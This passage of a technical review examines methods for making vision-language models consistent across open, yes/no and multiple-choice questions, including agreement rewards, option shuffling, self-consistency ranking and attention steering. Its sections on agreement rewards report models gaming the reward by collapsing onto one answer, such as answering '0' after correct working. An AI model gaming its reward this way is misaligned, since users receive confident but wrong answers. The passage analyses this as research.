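Chou and colleagues also adapted each model on three rewordings of an OKVQA question and then asked the original question. Accuracy rose from 54.1% to 58.6% for Qwen2-VL and from 54.7% to 56.1% for LLaVA-Next, but fell from 55.1% to 54.0% for LLaVA-1.5. Varied wording helped the two newer models on the original question without their being given any additional correct answers. The method requires access to the model's parameters and several extra passes through the model for every question.

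### A comparison with unreliable results

*Grounded Visual Factualization* (Morbiato, Romano and Persona, 2025) describes a method that comes closer to mixing formats. For an image of two apples, the training set contains the open question "how many apples are in the image?" and a misleading yes/no question, "are there three apples in the image?", with the answer "no, there are only two". The method also tags the questions, for example as being about a count, and adds a loss for factual errors. Morbiato and colleagues report that it beats standard fine-tuning on both open and yes/no questions.

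These results are not usable as evidence. Morbiato and colleagues call their own experimental results "fabricated" in their introduction. That might be a slip of wording, but some of the scores also don't match the number of test questions. Each type of error has 30 open test questions, so accuracy can only be a multiple of 1/30, such as 0.300 or 0.333, but the reported scores include 0.310 and 0.580.

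The extra loss could not have worked as described either. It adds a fixed penalty whenever the model's finished answer contradicts a known fact:

$$L_{\text{fact}} = \sum_k \gamma_k \, I[\text{the answer contradicts fact } k],$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the size of the penalty. Fine-tuning needs to know how the loss changes when the parameters change slightly. A slight change usually leaves the finished answer as it was, so the penalty stays the same and gives the training no direction. A trainer could use such a penalty as a reward in reinforcement learning, but Morbiato and colleagues add it to an ordinary supervised loss.

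They nevertheless credit this loss with the largest improvement, based on a comparison that removes one component at a time. Their figures show a bigger drop from removing the tags than from removing the loss. Since the loss could not have affected the model, the comparison can't show which component helps, and there is no reliable gain to explain.

### What the direct baseline shows

Morbiato and colleagues' scores for standard fine-tuning are identical to those in an earlier experiment. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces VHTest, a benchmark built from 1,200 computer-generated images designed to make models hallucinate. It covers eight types of error, including shape, color, position and number. Each image comes with an open question and a yes/no version of that question.

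Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 960 of the open questions. They trained the vision encoder as well as the connector and the language model, which gave the best overall results in their tests.

Accuracy on the open test questions rose from 22.9% to 29.6%, or from 55 to 71 correct answers out of 240. Accuracy on the yes/no versions rose from 55.7% to 58.8%, although the model had not trained on that format. The yes/no gain amounts to only about seven questions, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, training only on open questions might also improve yes/no answers, which would leave less for multi-format training to add.

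The changes also differed by type of error. The largest gain was on open questions about position, where accuracy rose from 33.3% to 53.3%. In counting, the model correctly answered two more of the 30 open questions and one fewer of the yes/no questions.

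## Training on agreement itself

Multi-format fine-tuning can make a model more consistent, but an agreement objective rewards consistency directly. It is attractive because it needs few or no training examples labeled with correct answers.

Researchers have long used agreement to estimate accuracy. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimated the accuracy of several classifiers without labels, using how often their predictions agreed or broke a logical rule. The estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy. But those classifiers had not been trained to agree, and such training can weaken the link between agreement and accuracy.

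### Which way the objective pushes

Suppose a model answers two equivalent yes/no questions about a picture. It gives the correct answer to one with probability $p_1$ and to the other with probability $p_2$. If it samples the answers independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$A = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Training changes $p_1$ in whichever direction raises $A$, and the slope gives that direction:

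$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial p_1} = 2p_2 - 1.$$

The slope depends only on how the model answers the other question. If $p_2 = 0.7$, the slope is +0.4, and training raises $p_1$, so the first answer is correct more often. If $p_2 = 0.3$, the slope is −0.4, and training lowers $p_1$, even if the model was answering the first question correctly. For example, with $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.3$, the answers agree 46% of the time. Lowering $p_1$ to zero would raise agreement to 70% but make the first answer always wrong.

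Training on correct labels has no such dependence. If a correct first answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is $p_1$, so its slope with respect to $p_1$ is always 1. Minimizing the supervised loss, $-\log p_1$, also raises $p_1$ in every case, and its gradient is steepest when $p_1$ is low.

Since training adjusts both answers, each affects the other, and the more confident one determines where both end up. Let $u = 2p_1 - 1$ and $v = 2p_2 - 1$, so that $A = (1+uv)/2$. If training moves the two probabilities separately and at the same rate, $u$ changes in proportion to $v$ and $v$ in proportion to $u$, so their sum keeps its sign. Both answers therefore end up right if $p_1 + p_2$ starts above 1 and wrong if it starts below 1. For example, starting values of 0.6 and 0.7 lead to two correct answers, and 0.6 and 0.3 lead to two wrong ones. A real model shares its parameters across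 all questions, so training on one picture also affects its answers about others, but training still tends to strengthen whatever the model already favors.

A trainer can add the agreement reward, weighted by $\gamma$, to an accuracy reward. The slope for $p_1$ is then $1 + \gamma(2p_2 - 1)$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ this lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so agreement can strengthen or weaken the push toward the labeled answer but never reverse it. If the label is wrong, the agreement term can therefore at most weaken the push toward the wrong answer.

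### Collapse onto shared errors

An open count has many possible answers, and the one that leads at the start tends to take over. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, analyzed a model that earns a reward for agreeing with its own other answers to the same question. In the simplest version of their analysis, the probability $p_i$ of answer $i$ changes at the rate

$$p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big).$$

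Suppose a picture shows three dogs and the model answers "2" with probability 0.5, "3" with 0.4 and "4" with 0.1. The squares of these probabilities sum to 0.42. Only the probability of "2" is higher than that, so training makes "2" more likely and the correct answer, "3", less likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reports a similar result for rewards based on a majority vote, where the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1 whether or not that answer is right.

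Trainers often try to prevent this by adding an exploration term that keeps the model's answers varied. Hwang and Hwang calculated how strong this term must be when it pulls all answers toward equal probability. With ten possible answers, only collapsed outcomes are stable at strengths below 0.1, and only an even spread is stable above 0.28. In between, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. But a pull that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep the correct answer among the samples but cannot make it the most common one. In a test on mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and kept more correct answers among the samples, but lowered the accuracy of single answers.

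Training on text problems has shown both the early benefit of rewarding agreement and the later collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The model answered each problem 32 times and earned a reward for every answer that matched the most common one. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at about double the starting level. On two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on correct answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then dropped steeply, while the reward for agreement rose sharply. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

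A model that gives the same answer to every question agrees with itself perfectly, which is a more extreme failure than settling on the wrong count for one picture. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes two examples from Qwen2.5-3B. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution and how fast a wheel could turn, the model worked out 68.4 grams and the correct formula for the speed. It then gave "0" as its final answer to both and earned the full reward.

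In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell with every tested method that based its reward on the model's own outputs. When the fall began depended mainly on what the model knew before training. Training on small, specialized datasets avoided the fall. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping early and using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when, so the method still needs some correct answers.

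Asking a question in both yes/no and multiple-choice form should reduce the reward for always giving the same answer. If "yes" sometimes matches option A and sometimes option B, a model that always answers "yes" and "A" will often contradict itself. Using two formats does not correct errors that the model makes in both.

*Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a text-only method of this kind. Another model rephrased each mathematics problem, and the most common answer to each version served as the label for the other. A control also trained on both versions but took each version's label from the answers to that same version. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

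| Training | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Own majority, original problems only | 58.6% | 38.8% |
| Own majority, both versions | 59.8% | 40.0% |
| Majority from the other version | 60.3% | 40.9% |

Adding the rephrased problems raised each model's score by a little over one point. Exchanging the labels added another 0.5 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. More than half the gain therefore came from having more, and more varied, problems, and the rest came from requiring agreement between versions. Even with the exchange, training collapsed on one dataset, though it was stable on another.

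All these runs used text, but a multimodal model can go wrong in a similar way. In Khanbayov and Kurban's chart experiment, agreement rose as accuracy fell.

### Rewarding agreement between equivalent questions

Results were more hopeful for ConVLM, which Jing and colleagues trained on pairs of equivalent questions about images. Rewarding agreement alone nearly doubled the share of pairs the model answered correctly.

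GPT-4.1 wrote two questions about each of 5,000 MSCOCO images, using the image, its captions and its labeled boxes. One was usually a yes/no question, and the other offered two options. In one example, a model had to say whether there were more people on a sidewalk than cars on the road, and then whether the number of people was greater or less than the number of cars. GPT-4.1 also supplied the answers, but these were often wrong, frequently for both questions in a pair.

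The training method was *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, here eight, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes an *advantage* by comparing each reward with the others in its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If six of the eight answers are right (reward 1) and two are wrong (reward 0), each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A limit on how much any answer's probability can change in one update keeps training stable. GRPO often includes a penalty for drifting far from the original model, but Jing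 and colleagues left it out.

Each answer received a reward of 1 for matching GPT-4.1's answer, plus up to 0.5 for agreeing with the model's answers to the equivalent question. Agreement could be computed in two ways. The *sample-wise* reward pairs answers by number, so the third answer to one question gets the bonus if it agrees with the third answer to the other. The *group-wise* reward compares each answer with all eight answers to the other question and uses the share that agree.

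The two rewards have the same average, but GRPO treats them differently. Suppose the model answers one question "yes" four times and "no" four times, and five of its eight answers to the other question support "yes". Under the group-wise reward, each "yes" earns 5/8 and each "no" earns 3/8. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if all eight answers had supported "yes". A group-wise reward used alone therefore trains the model as strongly toward a narrow majority as toward a unanimous one. The sample-wise reward is noisier but preserves more of the difference between the two cases, which may be why it worked slightly better.

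The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Robust accuracy is the share of ConVBench pairs with both answers correct. V\*Bench is a separate set of visual questions.

| Training | Consistency | Robust accuracy | V\*Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 33.2% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy and agreement, weight 0.5 | 69.3% | 64.4% | 80.2% |
| Accuracy and agreement, weight 0.3 | 67.4% | 60.3% | 76.3% |
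| Agreement only, sample-wise | 67.1% | 61.7% | 75.5% |
| Agreement only, group-wise | 66.8% | 59.2% | 72.8% |
| Both rewards, different training data | 49.9% | 41.7% | 75.4% |

Training on agreement alone raised robust accuracy from 33% to 62%. It also reduced the share of pairs with two wrong answers from 8.7% to 5.4%, so the model did not become consistent by getting both answers wrong. Most of the improvement came from pairs where the model had contradicted itself before this training.

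The starting scores help explain this. They imply that the untrained model answered 62% of individual questions correctly, so $p_1 + p_2$ averaged about 1.25, on the favorable side of 1. They also suggest that the model was much better at one kind of question than the other. If its successes on the two kinds were independent, accuracies of about 86% and 39% would produce the reported scores. Agreement training could then have raised accuracy on the weaker kind toward that on the stronger one.

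As with DeepSeek-VL2-tiny, accuracy below chance may mean that some replies were in an unexpected form. Agreement training could correct these too. It counts two answers as agreeing if both match GPT-4.1's answers or neither does. A correct "yes" followed by an unreadable multiple-choice answer gets no reward, so training favors the expected form. Some of the gain may therefore come from better formatting instead of better vision.

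This scoring also means that the agreement-only run still used GPT-4.1's answers, but only to establish which answer to one question goes with which answer to the other. This was an advantage when GPT-4.1 was wrong about both questions in a pair, because the agreement reward was unaffected while the accuracy reward reinforced both errors. If only one of the two labels was wrong, however, the agreement reward favored contradictory answers.

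The effect of adding agreement to an accuracy reward is less clear. Jing and colleagues did not report a run with the accuracy reward alone, and their run labelled "without consistency" only lowered the agreement weight from 0.5 to 0.3. The full method's robust accuracy was 2.7 points higher than the agreement-only run's, or about 18 of the 686 pairs, and 4.2 points higher than the lower-weight run's. These differences could be partly due to chance, and the scores don't show a steady trend as the agreement weight increases.

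The choice of training questions mattered more than either reward. When Jing and colleagues replaced the questions with 5,000 examples from another dataset, robust accuracy was only 41.7%. Most of the ConVBench questions came from the same kind of automatic procedure as the original training questions, with images from the same source, so the training data closely resembled the test. On V\*Bench, which was less similar, changing the data lowered the score by only about five points.

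Supervised fine-tuning on the same data was a strong competitor:

| Training | Consistency | Robust accuracy | V\*Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 72.6% | 67.0% | 57.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.3% | 64.4% | 80.2% |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 67.9% | 76.0% |

Multi-format supervised fine-tuning had no agreement objective, yet it produced more consistent answers than reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement. It worked at least as well on questions like those in training. However, its accuracy on V\*Bench fell 6.7 points below the untrained model's, while reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 15.8 points. That favors reinforcement learning for a model with varied uses. But the two runs differ in both the training algorithm and the agreement reward, so the result does not show that rewarding agreement protected the model's other abilities.

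Robust accuracy on the 100 complex counting pairs also rose, from 38% to 55% for the 3B model and from 29% to 62% for the 7B model. The 3B model's gain was well below its average across all six categories, and nearly half of its counting pairs still had at least one wrong answer.

### Shuffling the answer options

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of adding agreement to an accuracy reward, using multiple-choice questions. It compares its method, ACRE, with ordinary GRPO, using the same starting model and the same 9,200 examples for both.

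Training on agreement was meant to fix a mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its final choice. A model might reason correctly but choose the wrong option, or reason badly and choose the right one by luck. Rewarding only the final answer discourages good reasoning in the first case and encourages bad reasoning in the second. On MathVista, a mathematics benchmark with images, ordinary GRPO lowered the rate at which reasoning matched the answer from 85.2% to 81.3%, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

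During ACRE training, the model writes its reasoning and chooses an option. The trainer then shuffles the options, gives the model the same reasoning again, and asks for another choice. On top of the usual reward for its first answer, the model earns a bonus that depends on both choices:

| Choices before and after shuffling | Bonus |
|---|---|
| Both right | 1 |
| Only one right | 0.9 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0.3 |
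| Both wrong, different answers | 0 |

Most of this bonus rewards accuracy. Moving from one right choice to two adds only 0.1. If the first choice is wrong, correcting it after the shuffle earns three times as much as repeating it. Repeating a wrong choice still earns something, so the model has a slight incentive to do so, but a much weaker one than under a pure agreement reward.

Average accuracy with the bonus was 2.2 points higher than with ordinary GRPO on three video benchmarks (63.7% against 61.5%) and 1.5 points higher on two mathematics benchmarks (59.8% against 58.3%). Most of the video gain came from MMVU (65.6% against 60.8%). Huang and colleagues also used MMVU to compare different bonus values, so its score may overstate how well the chosen values work. But even the worst values gave 62.9%, better than ordinary GRPO.

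Those comparisons suggest that rewarding two matching wrong answers matters less than the rest of the bonus. Without that reward, accuracy on MMVU was 64.3%, so most of the advantage remained. Raising the reward from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 62.9%. These results are consistent with the slope calculation, which implies that agreement is more useful when a correct label decides which answers should agree.

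The gains in agreement were larger. With ACRE, the model kept the same answer on MMVU after the options were shuffled 74.6% of the time, compared with 49.8% after ordinary GRPO and 31.4% before reinforcement learning. But on another video benchmark, TempCompass, the rate was only 17.3% even with ACRE. Huang and colleagues found that the model's reasoning often ended by naming a letter, as in "option C". A model that copies this letter gives a different answer once the options are shuffled, much as a model trained with a number in the prompt can copy the number instead of counting.

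With ACRE, the model processes each training example twice, which increased training time by 24% in one comparison. ACRE also depends on correct labels. Its shuffled questions all have the same format, so it mainly trains inner consistency. The results do not show whether the same bonus would improve consistency between formats, such as an open counting question and a yes/no question.

### Using short answers to rank long descriptions

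Models are often more reliable when answering a short question than when writing a long description. A model may mention a potted plant in its caption and then correctly answer no when asked whether the picture contains one. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to train models without human labels.

They first checked that the short answers were accurate enough to judge the descriptions. A person reviewed LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to 100 questions. Its "no" answers were correct 94% of the time for the presence of an object, 80% for attributes, and 77% for relations between objects. In the slope calculation, the short answer about an object has a $p_2$ well above one half, so agreement with it usually makes the description more accurate.

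The training data for captions took four steps:

1. The model writes three detailed captions of an image.
2. A program extracts the objects that each caption mentions and turns them into questions such as "Is there a knife in the image?"
3. The same model answers these questions, and each "no" counts as a contradiction.
4. For each pair of captions, the one with fewer contradictions becomes the preferred response and the other the rejected one.

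Han and colleagues added a similar set for question answering, in which the model first described the image and then answered. GPT-4 extracted the claims about attributes and relations. It did not judge whether they were true, but the method still relied somewhat on outside models.

They trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimization* (DPO). For an image and prompt $x$, preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

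$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_\text{ref}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_\text{ref}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $p_\text{ref}$ is the original model's probability, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start of training both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Since the model gives its short answers before training, they work as fixed, imperfect labels, and the long descriptions cannot pull them toward a shared error as training proceeds.

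Han and colleagues measured hallucination on the AMBER benchmark as the share of captions that mention something absent from the image. The table also shows coverage, the share of objects in the images that the captions mention.

| Model | Hallucination before | Hallucination after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% | 10.3% | 51.4% | 50.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 49.5% | 32.4% | 63.1% | 59.7% |

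The result for LLaVA-1.5-7B compares well with the 16.4% of RLAIF-V, an earlier method that used a 34-billion-parameter model as the judge. The more recent Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved less, and its rate fell from 26.6% to 25.2%. On Object HalBench, a different test of captions, its rate fell from 15.1% to 11.5%.

The training also lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on yes/no questions about relations, from 73.9% to 64.5%. AMBER appears to score how well a model detects false claims. If so, the trained model detected 87% of the false relations, up from 60%, but only 55% of the relations it rejected were false, down from 72%. It had become much more likely to say no. The right answer to AMBER's questions about absent objects is always no, so this bias may explain some of the rise in accuracy there, from 71.5% to 91.7%. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on relations, by contrast, rose by nine points.

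Han and colleagues also varied the training data and the ranking rule for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In most of these comparisons, they give the model's hallucination rate before fine-tuning as 29.4% instead of 36.4%, so the full method lowers the rate by either 19 or 26 points, depending on the starting figure. The F1 score in the table is for yes/no questions.

| Training pairs | Hallucination | F1 |
|---|---|---|
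| None | 29.4% | 77.7 |
| Captions only | 12.5% | 83.3 |
| Question answering only | 33.6% | 79.9 |
| Both | 10.3% | 85.2 |
| Captions, also checking attributes and relations | 15.2% | 83.2 |
| Captions, ranked by share of claims contradicted | 14.6% | 80.3 |
| Both, preferred response has at least as many claims | 25.9% | 80.4 |

Checking attributes and relations in the captions made the results slightly worse, which fits with the short answers about them being less reliable. Extra checks help only if they are accurate enough.

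The ranking rule favors captions with fewer claims, because they have fewer chances of contradiction. When Han and colleagues required the preferred response to contain at least as many claims as the rejected one, coverage rose to 57.8%, but the hallucination rate also rose, to 25.9%. Much of the original improvement may therefore come from leaving out doubtful details. The requirement also removed 53% of the training pairs, so the smaller training set could explain part of the difference. Shorter captions do not explain all of the improvement, since LLaVA-NeXT-7B hallucinated less after training even when its captions were twice as long as the untrained model's.

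This method has so far been of little use for counting. Both the original and the trained LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "several" when asked how many oysters were in a picture of five. Han and colleagues attribute such failures to the lack of outside supervision. The ranking also misses any wrong count that the model's short answers agree with.

### What the model can learn without the image

A higher reward can also come from better reasoning about the text, with no improvement in how the model uses the image. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, tested this by training with GRPO on problems with needed information removed. They replaced the images with blank ones or random ones from the dataset, or removed the problem text, but still based the reward on the correct answer to the original problem.

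They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on about 2,100 geometry problems and tested them on intact problems from four visual mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 50.9% |
| Intact | 44.7% | 53.5% |
| Blank images | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Random images | 42.5% | 54.2% |
| Problem text removed | 42.3% | 53.5% |

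The 3B model got about half of the normal gain when trained without any relevant images. The 7B model got nearly all of the normal gain when trained with blank images, and slightly more than the normal gain with random ones. Rewarding correct answers evidently helped the models in a way that did not depend on the training images, perhaps by improving how they reason through the problem.

Testing the models with blank images also shows how much they rely on the pictures. Normal training raised the 3B model's accuracy by 5.0 points with the real images and 2.3 points with blank ones, so roughly half of its gain depended on seeing the test images. The 7B model gained 2.6 points with real images and 1.5 with blank ones. The models did use the pictures, and normal training made them slightly more dependent on them, but a good part of the improvement did not depend on seeing them.

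These were mostly mathematics problems, many of which state important facts in the text. A question about a photograph of dogs gives a model far less to work out from the words. Even when models trained on CLEVR, a dataset of questions about rendered objects, blank images produced most of the normal gain for the 3B model and slightly more than the normal gain for the 7B model. The test benchmarks were still mathematical, so this result does not show that blank images can teach a model to count objects in an image.

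The finding bears on ACRE's gains in visual mathematics. ACRE's bonus might have taught the model to follow its own reasoning more faithfully, which would raise accuracy without improving perception. That would still be useful, but it would not help a model that had failed to see an object in the image. In one example, Huang and colleagues found that the trained model paid more attention to the answer options, which are also text.

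An agreement reward makes it even easier for a model to learn without using the image. An accuracy reward on a well-balanced set of questions is hard to earn consistently from a blank picture, because the correct answers depend on what the original image showed. But a model can earn the full agreement reward without seeing the image by answering "no" to "are there more people than cars?" and "fewer" to the matching question about people. ConVLM's gains on V\*Bench suggest that it learned more than this, since giving matching answers brings no advantage there. However, Jing and colleagues did not report training with blank images, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from looking at the picture more accurately.

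## How the question's form changes where the model looks

An agreement objective compares a model's answers without regard to how the model reached them. In *Tinted Frames*, Fan, Luo and colleagues examined the model's internals to find out why its answers differ between question formats. They argue that a model attends less to the relevant part of the image when a question is closed (yes/no or multiple-choice) than when it is open, and that it answers less accurately as a result. If so, training that restores the lost attention should make the answers both more consistent and more accurate.

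### Tracing an answer back to the picture

A language model processes its tokens in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token receives information from itself and earlier tokens, in proportions set by *attention weights* that add up to 1 for each token. The weights of a single layer can be misleading because information often travels in stages. For example, the word "dogs" in the question may receive information from the image tokens that show dogs in one layer, and the answer may then receive it from that word in a later layer.

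*Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), adds up these indirect routes. Each layer also passes a token's existing information forward, so rollout mixes the attention matrix $W$ with the identity matrix $I$ in equal parts:

$$A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}W^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I.$$

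As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, this amounts to multiplying the weights along each route and then summing over the routes. Suppose two layers have the same mixed weights. The answer position takes 0.1 from an image token showing a dog, 0.3 from the word "dogs" and 0.6 from itself, and the word takes 0.3 from the image token. The image token's share of the answer is then

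$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.25.$$

Fan and colleagues added a correction for token order, since early tokens can pass information to more of the others. They then measured *visual energy*, the total weight running from the answer to the image tokens, and *box attention*, the part of that weight that falls inside a box around the relevant object. Both are estimates, because the equal mix is an assumption and a weight shows how much information one token takes from another but not which information.

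### The same question in three formats

The main test used 10,000 questions from GQA, a dataset of photographs with labeled objects and relations. GPT-5.1 rewrote them so that each had an open, a yes/no and a multiple-choice version. For example, the open question "What is the material of the chair?" became the yes/no question "Is the chair made of leather?" and a multiple-choice question with the options leather, fabric, wood and plastic. A smaller test used about 300 questions from V\*Bench, where the relevant object is a tiny part of a large image.

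In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, box attention on the GQA questions was 19% for the open format, about 12% for yes/no and 13% for multiple choice. On the V\*Bench questions, it fell by about half. More attention went to "sink tokens", which attract attention despite showing nothing relevant. The formats were similar in the early layers and diverged at around layers 12 to 22, where the model combines text with image. Changing the question itself had about three times as much effect as changing the instruction after it, such as "answer with yes or no".

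Box attention followed the same pattern in four other models, but visual energy did not always. In Gemma3, yes/no questions could draw more total attention to the image than open ones. The question's form therefore has a more general effect on where attention goes than on how much of it the image receives.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a drop in attention is not necessarily a fault. A closed question may be easier. For example, checking whether a chair is leather could require less visual information than naming its material.

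To test whether the closed formats cause errors, the researchers took the questions that a model had answered correctly in open form and counted how often it failed at least one of the two closed versions. On GQA, three of the models failed more than 15% of the time, and the highest rate was 26%. On SeedBench, a broader set of visual questions, the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 38%, and counting and spatial relations were among the worst categories.

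Some of these failures may come from errors in converting the questions. Human checkers judged 96.5% of sampled open-to-yes/no conversions and 94.8% of open-to-multiple-choice conversions correct. Faulty conversions could therefore affect up to 8.7% of the GQA questions, which would account for more than half of a 15% failure rate. They could not explain the 38% failure rate on SeedBench, where the multiple-choice questions were the originals and 92.6% of the yes/no conversions were correct.

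### Steering the attention back

Fan and colleagues next changed the attention weights while the model answered closed questions. In one version, they scaled up the weights on all image tokens to match the visual energy of the open question. In the other, they kept the total fixed and moved weight into the box around the relevant object. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

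| Intervention | V\*Bench, yes/no | V\*Bench, multiple choice | GQA, yes/no | GQA, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the whole image | +2.7 | +1.6 | about +0.2 | about +0.2 |
| More attention inside the box | +2.0 | +2.9 | about +1.3 | about +1.3 |

The V\*Bench gains are only five to nine questions each, though accuracy rose steadily as the steering became stronger. The GQA gain from box steering is more convincing, at about 130 questions per format. Because the intervention changed only the attention weights, the results are good evidence that attention affects some of the answers.

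These results do not support the stronger claim in the abstract of *Tinted Frames* that misplaced attention is the "principal cause" of the inconsistency. A gain of 1.3 points is small beside a failure rate above 15%, even considering that the failure rate covers both closed formats and only questions the model answered correctly in open form. Box steering also gives the model outside help, because the boxes come from human labels. Pointing a model at the right object might improve its answers to open questions just as much, in which case the gain would have little to do with format. *Tinted Frames* does not report tests of steering on open questions or with misplaced boxes.

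An older result shows why testing with the wrong boxes matters. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied two methods that train a model to rely on the image regions people consider important. On a test whose common answers differ from those in training, one method raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Training on irrelevant regions gave 48.0%, and training on random ones gave 48.1%. The training seems to have helped by weakening the model's habitual answers, regardless of which regions it emphasized. These methods train the model rather than steer it, so box steering might still pass such a test. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) includes a comparable control for spatial questions. Steering randomly chosen attention heads, the parallel units that compute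 attention within a layer, did not reproduce the gains from steering selected ones.

A model can also attend to the right place and still answer incorrectly. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the deeper layers of several models concentrated on the relevant region even when the answer was wrong, but highlighting that region in the picture raised accuracy. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model in the format experiments, on altered pictures, such as animals with an unusual number of legs. The model attended to the correct details but still miscounted.

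In these cases, the model's expectations seem to override what it detects. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, examined such conflicts in eleven models. They asked three LLaVA models yes/no questions, each paired with two photographs that required opposite answers. Accuracy was 22 to 37 points lower when the photograph contradicted the answer the model gave without any image, and steering attention left accuracy on those photographs essentially unchanged. Across their experiments, removing the image's influence was much easier than strengthening it. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports the same asymmetry. Replacing internal vectors could push a model away from the answer in the image but never toward it, although the visual information was present either way.

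A model's bias toward answering "yes" may therefore persist even if it attends to the right part of the image. Misplaced attention is a plausible cause of some inconsistencies between a model's answers to different question formats, particularly about small objects, but a fixed preference for one answer needs a different remedy.

### Training a few extra tokens

The training method in *Tinted Frames* keeps the whole model frozen. It inserts eight learned vectors between the question and the instruction in every yes/no prompt, and a different eight in every multiple-choice prompt. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this trains only about 57,000 parameters. To make the training data, a language model rewrote 10,000 examples from LLaVA's instruction-tuning set into all three formats.

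The loss has one part for correct answers and another for matching the attention of the open question:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + 5c\sum_f \Big[(E_f - E_{\text{open}})^2 + D(P_f, P_{\text{open}})\Big].$$

Here $f$ stands for the two closed formats, $E$ is visual energy, $P$ is the distribution of attention over the image, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The factor $c$ is the model's confidence in the correct answer, so the open question has less influence when the model would probably answer it incorrectly.

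The answer loss is the usual cross-entropy and covers all three formats. For the open question, this loss has no parameters to update, because the open prompt contains no learned vectors and the model is frozen. The open question therefore serves only as a reference for the other two formats.

With the answer loss alone, the method is a very small case of multi-format fine-tuning. The attention loss resembles an agreement objective, except that it compares the model's attention rather than its answers. Fan and colleagues tested each loss separately on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using four benchmarks with closed questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

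| Training | RealWorldQA | MMMU-Pro | POPE | V\*Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| Answer loss only | 64.8 | 32.9 | 87.1 | 65.7 | 62.6 |
| Attention loss only | 64.6 | 31.3 | 83.4 | 64.0 | 60.8 |
| Both | 66.4 | 31.5 | 88.7 | 69.5 | 64.0 |

Training on correct answers in several formats barely raised the average by itself, but adding the attention loss raised it by another 1.4 points. Both runs used the same examples, so the amount of training data cannot explain this difference.

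However, the gain depends heavily on the settings. The full method averaged 62.4%, 62.9% and 62.7% with 4, 12 and 16 learned vectors per format instead of 8, close to the untrained model. Placing the vectors before the question lowered the average to 61.1%. Fan and colleagues report the result from the best setting and give no results from repeated runs. More than half of the attention loss's advantage also comes from V\*Bench. The scores there are consistent with a test of 233 questions, which would make the lead over the answer loss alone nine questions.

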